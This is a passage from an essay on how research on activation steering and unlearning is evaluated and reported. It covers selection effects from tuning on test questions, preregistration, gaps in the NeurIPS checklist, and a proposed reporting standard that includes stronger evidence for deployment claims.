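The broadest review, by Wehner and colleagues, covers more than 130 papers on representation engineering, the family of methods that includes steering. Only 35% of the papers report how the intervention changes the model's general abilities. Most papers test a method only on data similar to the data used to build it, and those that introduce a method rarely show where it fails.

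Wehner and colleagues also counted comparisons with prompting. Representation engineering controlled the behaviour better in 18 cases and worse in 7, but they warn that most of these comparisons come from papers promoting such methods. Benchmarks that test many methods together are less favourable to representation engineering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on two Gemma models. No steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' findings, but the two benchmarks use similar concepts and are not fully independent evidence.

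Nobody seems to have counted how many steering, editing or unlearning papers disclose a tuning set or the number of configurations tried. The closest work is *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), which scores each benchmark paper from 0 to 1 on five kinds of information about how the evaluation was run. Papers on AI agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and those on classical benchmarks averaged 0.66. These figures are rough because the audit covers only 12 papers and uses a new scoring scheme.

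Some papers already disclose their tuning well. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) reports searching 18 layers and about 14 strengths, so readers can work out that it tried around 250 configurations for each behaviour and model. Deshpande and colleagues mark every setting in their catalogue as fixed or varied. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report that they chose each method's default strength on their evaluation questions, which "may introduce some optimism". The inflation is probably tiny, because they chose one strength per method by its average over hundreds of concepts, and their main comparison shows a range of strengths.

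Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, report enough detail for readers to see how choosing versions by test score would have changed the result. They tested five versions of their steering method and chose one for each behaviour using 50 validation questions. On Gemma-2-9B, the chosen versions averaged 83.9% on 50 separate test questions per behaviour, slightly below a rival method's 84.4%. They also reported the test scores of all five versions. If they had picked the version with the best test score for each behaviour, their average would have been 85.1%, above the rival method's.

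### What critics have proposed

Most proposals for better reporting deal with flawed measures or distribution shift. Pres and colleagues want tests of steering to have four properties:

- The model writes open-ended answers.
- The measure takes account of how probable the model finds each answer, not only which answer it happens to give.
- Researchers can compare results between behaviours.
- Researchers can compare results with an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

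None of these would stop a team from picking its best configuration on the test questions. Pres and colleagues also ask researchers to state what output from the steered model would count as a success or a failure of steering. If researchers do this before the test, they can't switch to a more flattering measure afterwards.

Wehner and colleagues ask for tests on unfamiliar data and on models of different sizes, comparisons with the best current methods, null results, and the full distribution of effects, not just the average. Leaving out null results is a form of selection. If a team tries ten behaviours and reports only the six that worked, the average gain is too high even if the team tuned every vector on held-out questions.

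For unlearning, Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several question formats and hold back some questions in formats that developers haven't seen. They also want papers to define a threat model, which says what an attacker can do. A score means little unless readers know whether the attacker can download the weights, retrain the model, or compare it with an earlier version, and whether the attacker sees only the answer or also the probabilities behind it.

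Thaker and colleagues would go further and reserve the term "unlearning" for removing the influence of specific training data. Blocking a dangerous topic would count as censorship or alignment, whether or not the model learned the topic from known documents. This would make it harder to present a filter as evidence that knowledge is gone.

Of the proposals, preregistration deals most directly with selection. Researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes this for behavioural experiments on language models, such as tests of whether models share human biases. In the paper's template, researchers give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the rule for excluding answers and, if another model grades the answers, that model's version and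 instructions. They also report how many prompts and which models they tried during development.

To show how selective reporting can mislead, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. The models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on the version. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

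Vaccaro argues that preregistration is still useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because the low cost makes a hidden search easier. That seems right, but the low cost also makes it easier for outsiders to test a published configuration on new questions. Few people do this, and Vaccaro argues that the burden should fall on the researchers who know what they tried.

Another objection to preregistration is that researchers can explore first and register only what worked. For steering, this is mostly harmless if the final test uses fresh questions. Researchers could tune freely and register only the final test. This also addresses much of Hardt's complaint that preregistration is too restrictive for modern data analysis.

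### What the NeurIPS checklist leaves out

NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist to their papers. The version in Abdullaev and colleagues' paper has 16 questions, and three of them bear on selection:

- Does the paper give the data splits and hyperparameters, and explain how the researchers chose them?
- Does it report error bars or other information about statistical significance?
- Does it report the computing resources used? The guidance adds that authors should disclose whether the project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs.

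The checklist has no question about how many configurations the researchers tried or whether test scores influenced the choice. A team that chose its layer by test score could truthfully answer "yes" to the first question as long as it disclosed this. The question about compute comes closest to covering unreported attempts, but readers can't tell from a total in GPU hours whether a team tried 20 configurations or 2,000. The checklist also has no question about whether an intervention damages the model's other abilities.

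An older checklist covers selection better. The *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) from NAACL, a language processing conference, asks authors to report the validation score that corresponds to each test result. A large gap between the two would suggest that the validation score is inflated. A small gap is less informative, because a team that tuned on both sets would also have one.

### A reporting standard

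The following table combines these proposals with the failures described in earlier sections.

| What to report | Reason | A failure it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The origin of every tuning and test question | Shows whether the two sets overlap or share a quirk | Unlearning papers that trained and tested on the same questions |
| The number of configurations tried and the rule for choosing one | Determines how much luck could add | A win over prompting that Deshpande and colleagues' steered data owed to choosing by test score |
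| The score at the locked setting, with an interval | Removes the selection effect and shows the remaining uncertainty | The prompt optimizer GEPA's validation gain of 18.8 points, which shrank to 1.2 on held-out questions |
| The spread across inputs, including the share made worse | An average can hide harm | The third of questions that steering pushed the wrong way in Braun and colleagues' tests |
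| Baselines tuned with equal effort | A neglected rival makes any method look good | Steering vectors that lost to well-written prompts in Wu and colleagues' tests |
| Results on one unseen dataset | Shows whether the gain depends on the original questions | The ECO classifier that relied on a line added by the test software |
| Side effects | An intervention can reach its target by damaging the model | The loss of ordinary virology knowledge after RMU |
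| Code and raw outputs | Lets others check and rescore the results | The scoring error that doubled one of DoLa's gains |
| An outside replication, or a statement that none exists | Shows whether the result depends on one team's set-up | The much lower scores for LocFT-BF when a rival group tested it |

A paper should report how many configurations the team tried, including abandoned ones and any changes to prompts, graders or training data that the team made after seeing scores. An approximate number is far better than none. A gain of two standard errors is reasonable evidence if the team tried one configuration, but weak evidence if it kept the best of 100.

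Researchers should also say how similar the configurations were, because chance tends to raise or lower the scores of similar configurations together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) tests whether a published lead could be luck, given an assumed number of hidden attempts and an assumed correlation between them. The audit assumes these values because the leaderboards don't supply them. If a lead fails the audit, it is small enough for hidden attempts to explain, but the failure doesn't show that anyone made them.

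Intervals matter because many steering test sets are small. With 50 questions, as in the multiple-choice tests of Hundia and colleagues, a score of 84% has a 95% interval from about 71% to 92%. Ye and colleagues provide a good model, because their intervals for held-out leads account for differences between random splits and target behaviours as well as between questions. Reporting the held-out success rates alongside the leads would have been even better.

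A test of side effects needs to include questions that the intervention could plausibly damage. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that never recognized contradictions, accepting, for example, that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. Steering raised its accuracy on such questions to 100%, with no side effects, as long as the researchers added the steering vector only to those questions.

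They then added the same vector to questions the model already answered well, such as whether Bob is a friend of Alice if Alice is a friend of Bob. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model called valid conclusions contradictions. The vector had mostly made the model more likely to answer "contradiction". Tests on unrelated subjects might not reveal this, since their answers don't use that label. Held-out contradiction questions wouldn't have revealed it either, because a model that always answers "contradiction" gets them all right.

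For the last two items in the table, it helps to be precise about what others have checked. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of check:

- Recomputation runs the original analysis code on the released outputs again.
- Reproduction analyses the same outputs with independently written code.
- Replication makes new runs and collects new data.

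Only replication on new questions can detect a selection effect. The other two would return the same lucky score, although they are useful for finding mistakes. Two figures in that paper failed reproduction at first and had to be corrected, and the paper states that no replication exists. Saying so takes one sentence and prevents readers from mistaking released code for independent confirmation.

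### The minimum, and what a deployment claim needs

Not every paper needs to report everything in the table. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) is a useful precedent because it separates what researchers must report from what they should report. For example, they must name the exact model version, its configuration and the date of the study, and they should explain why they chose the model.

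A reasonable minimum for a paper on a safety intervention is to report where the questions came from, how many configurations were tried, how the final one was selected, the locked score with an interval, the spread across inputs, the results of at least one test for side effects, and whether the result has been replicated. Researchers should release code and outputs unless they have a good reason not to, such as dangerous instructions in the outputs. A paper without held-out questions can still be worth publishing, but it should call its result exploratory.

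The other requirements depend on the claim. A paper that says its method beats prompting needs to compare it with a well-tuned prompt. A paper that says its method makes a model more honest needs results on a second dataset, but one that only claims a better score on TruthfulQA doesn't.

A claim that people can rely on an intervention as a safeguard needs much stronger evidence:

| | Any paper | A deployment claim |
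|---|---|---|
| What to test | The locked configuration | The exact model, configuration and software that users will get |
| Questions | Held out from tuning | Also realistic requests, and attacks by people outside the team |
| Result | Average effect with an interval | Highest plausible failure rate, compared with a limit set in advance |
| Attackers | The access assumed in the test | A threat model that matches how the company releases the model |
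| Replication | A statement of whether one exists | A successful test by an outside group |

The first row matters because a steering strength chosen in one setting can be wrong in another. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that a strength calibrated in single-turn chat did not stay calibrated when the model worked as an agent. A company that tests a steered chatbot and then gives it tools would therefore need to test it again.

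The third row can require many more questions than steering papers normally use. If an intervention blocks all 50 harmful requests in a test, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is still almost 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 requests with no failures. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers will look for different ones.

### How much would this cost?

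The most important items take little extra compute or work. Feng and colleagues recommend tuning on 50 to 100 examples when compute is limited. A search over 200 configurations, with 100 questions each, takes 20,000 answers. Testing the winner and the unsteered model on 800 fresh questions adds 1,600 answers, or 8%. Counting the configurations tried takes almost no work if the team keeps logs from the start.

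Measuring side effects and comparing against strong baselines takes more resources, but a small test with a wide confidence interval is still more informative than no test. Yang, Jiang and colleagues ran the less demanding tests on all 500 concepts and the more demanding ones on a fixed set of 50. They used the same 50 for every method to keep the comparison fair. Full finetuning took so many resources that they trained and tested it on only 20 concepts.

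Writing fresh questions is probably the largest expense for a small team. Language models can write them quickly, but the questions may differ in style from the originals, so a fall in the score may not be due to selection. Setting aside some of the original questions at the start avoids this problem.

Vaccaro acknowledges that preregistration can force researchers to report an analysis they later recognize as poor. The template allows changes to the plan if researchers disclose and explain them, which seems a sensible compromise. A team that discovers a broken grader should fix it and report the scores from before and after the fix.

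### Hidden test sets

If only a benchmark's organizers can see its test questions, developers can't train on them or design a filter around their wording. Hidden questions are therefore attractive for testing unlearning, where public benchmarks have encouraged both practices. But hiding the questions doesn't fix a bad measure. A filter that recognizes multiple-choice questions about viruses could still pass a hidden test made up of them.

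Hidden tests are also harder to run for safety interventions than for ordinary chatbots. The organizers need to compare the changed model with the original and may want to retrain it, so they can't just send questions to a company's website. They would need the weights or the steering code, and would have to run everything themselves. Someone has to pay for this, and companies may not want to share their models.

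Repeated attempts can turn a hidden set into a tuning set, so organizers could limit teams to one or two attempts and publish the number each team used. They could also replace the questions regularly and release the old ones so others can check their quality. A held-out set helps only if researchers use it, and the two unlearning papers on PKU-SafeRLHF did not use the one available.

### Who could enforce the rules?

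Conferences have the most direct influence, since researchers want to publish there. Vaccaro suggests that conferences ask whether each study was preregistered and, if not, why, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested. A change at one large conference might spread to others. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for language-processing conferences, based its checklist largely on one from NeurIPS. Funding agencies could also make preregistration a condition of grants, as some already do for clinical trials.

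Existing enforcement is fairly weak. NeurIPS (2022) presents the checklist as a way to encourage good practice. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the instructions in *paper information checklist* allow them to leave out error bars that would take too much compute. Reviewers are supposed to consider the answers, but NeurIPS only tells them, in one set of instructions, to "feel free" to use the checklist.

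A fair objection to checklists is that they invite box-ticking. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a paper on steering, answers "yes" to the question about error bars because it tested 36 conditions of one kind and 25 of another, and repeated one study with a larger sample. Those tests may be valuable, but they aren't error bars. Abdullaev and colleagues also answer "yes", citing an experiment with ten random pairs of prompts, but their main table of steering results, with 50 test questions per behaviour, has no error bars.

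Researchers can most easily treat reporting as box-ticking when they can answer a question with "yes". If they are asked "How many configurations did you score before choosing this one, and on which questions?", they have to give a number and a description that a reviewer can compare with the paper. They could still lie or forget some attempts. Releasing logs would make misreporting riskier, and a test on fresh questions would limit the damage from a false count, because its result doesn't depend on the count.

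Checklists also can't make researchers publish disappointing results if conferences don't want them. NeurIPS (2026) has a category for negative results, but it requires them to be surprising, important and backed by deeper analysis. Showing that a steering vector failed on four of ten behaviours would probably not qualify. So such failures need to appear in the paper that introduces the method, and reviewers would have to stop treating them as a reason to reject the paper.
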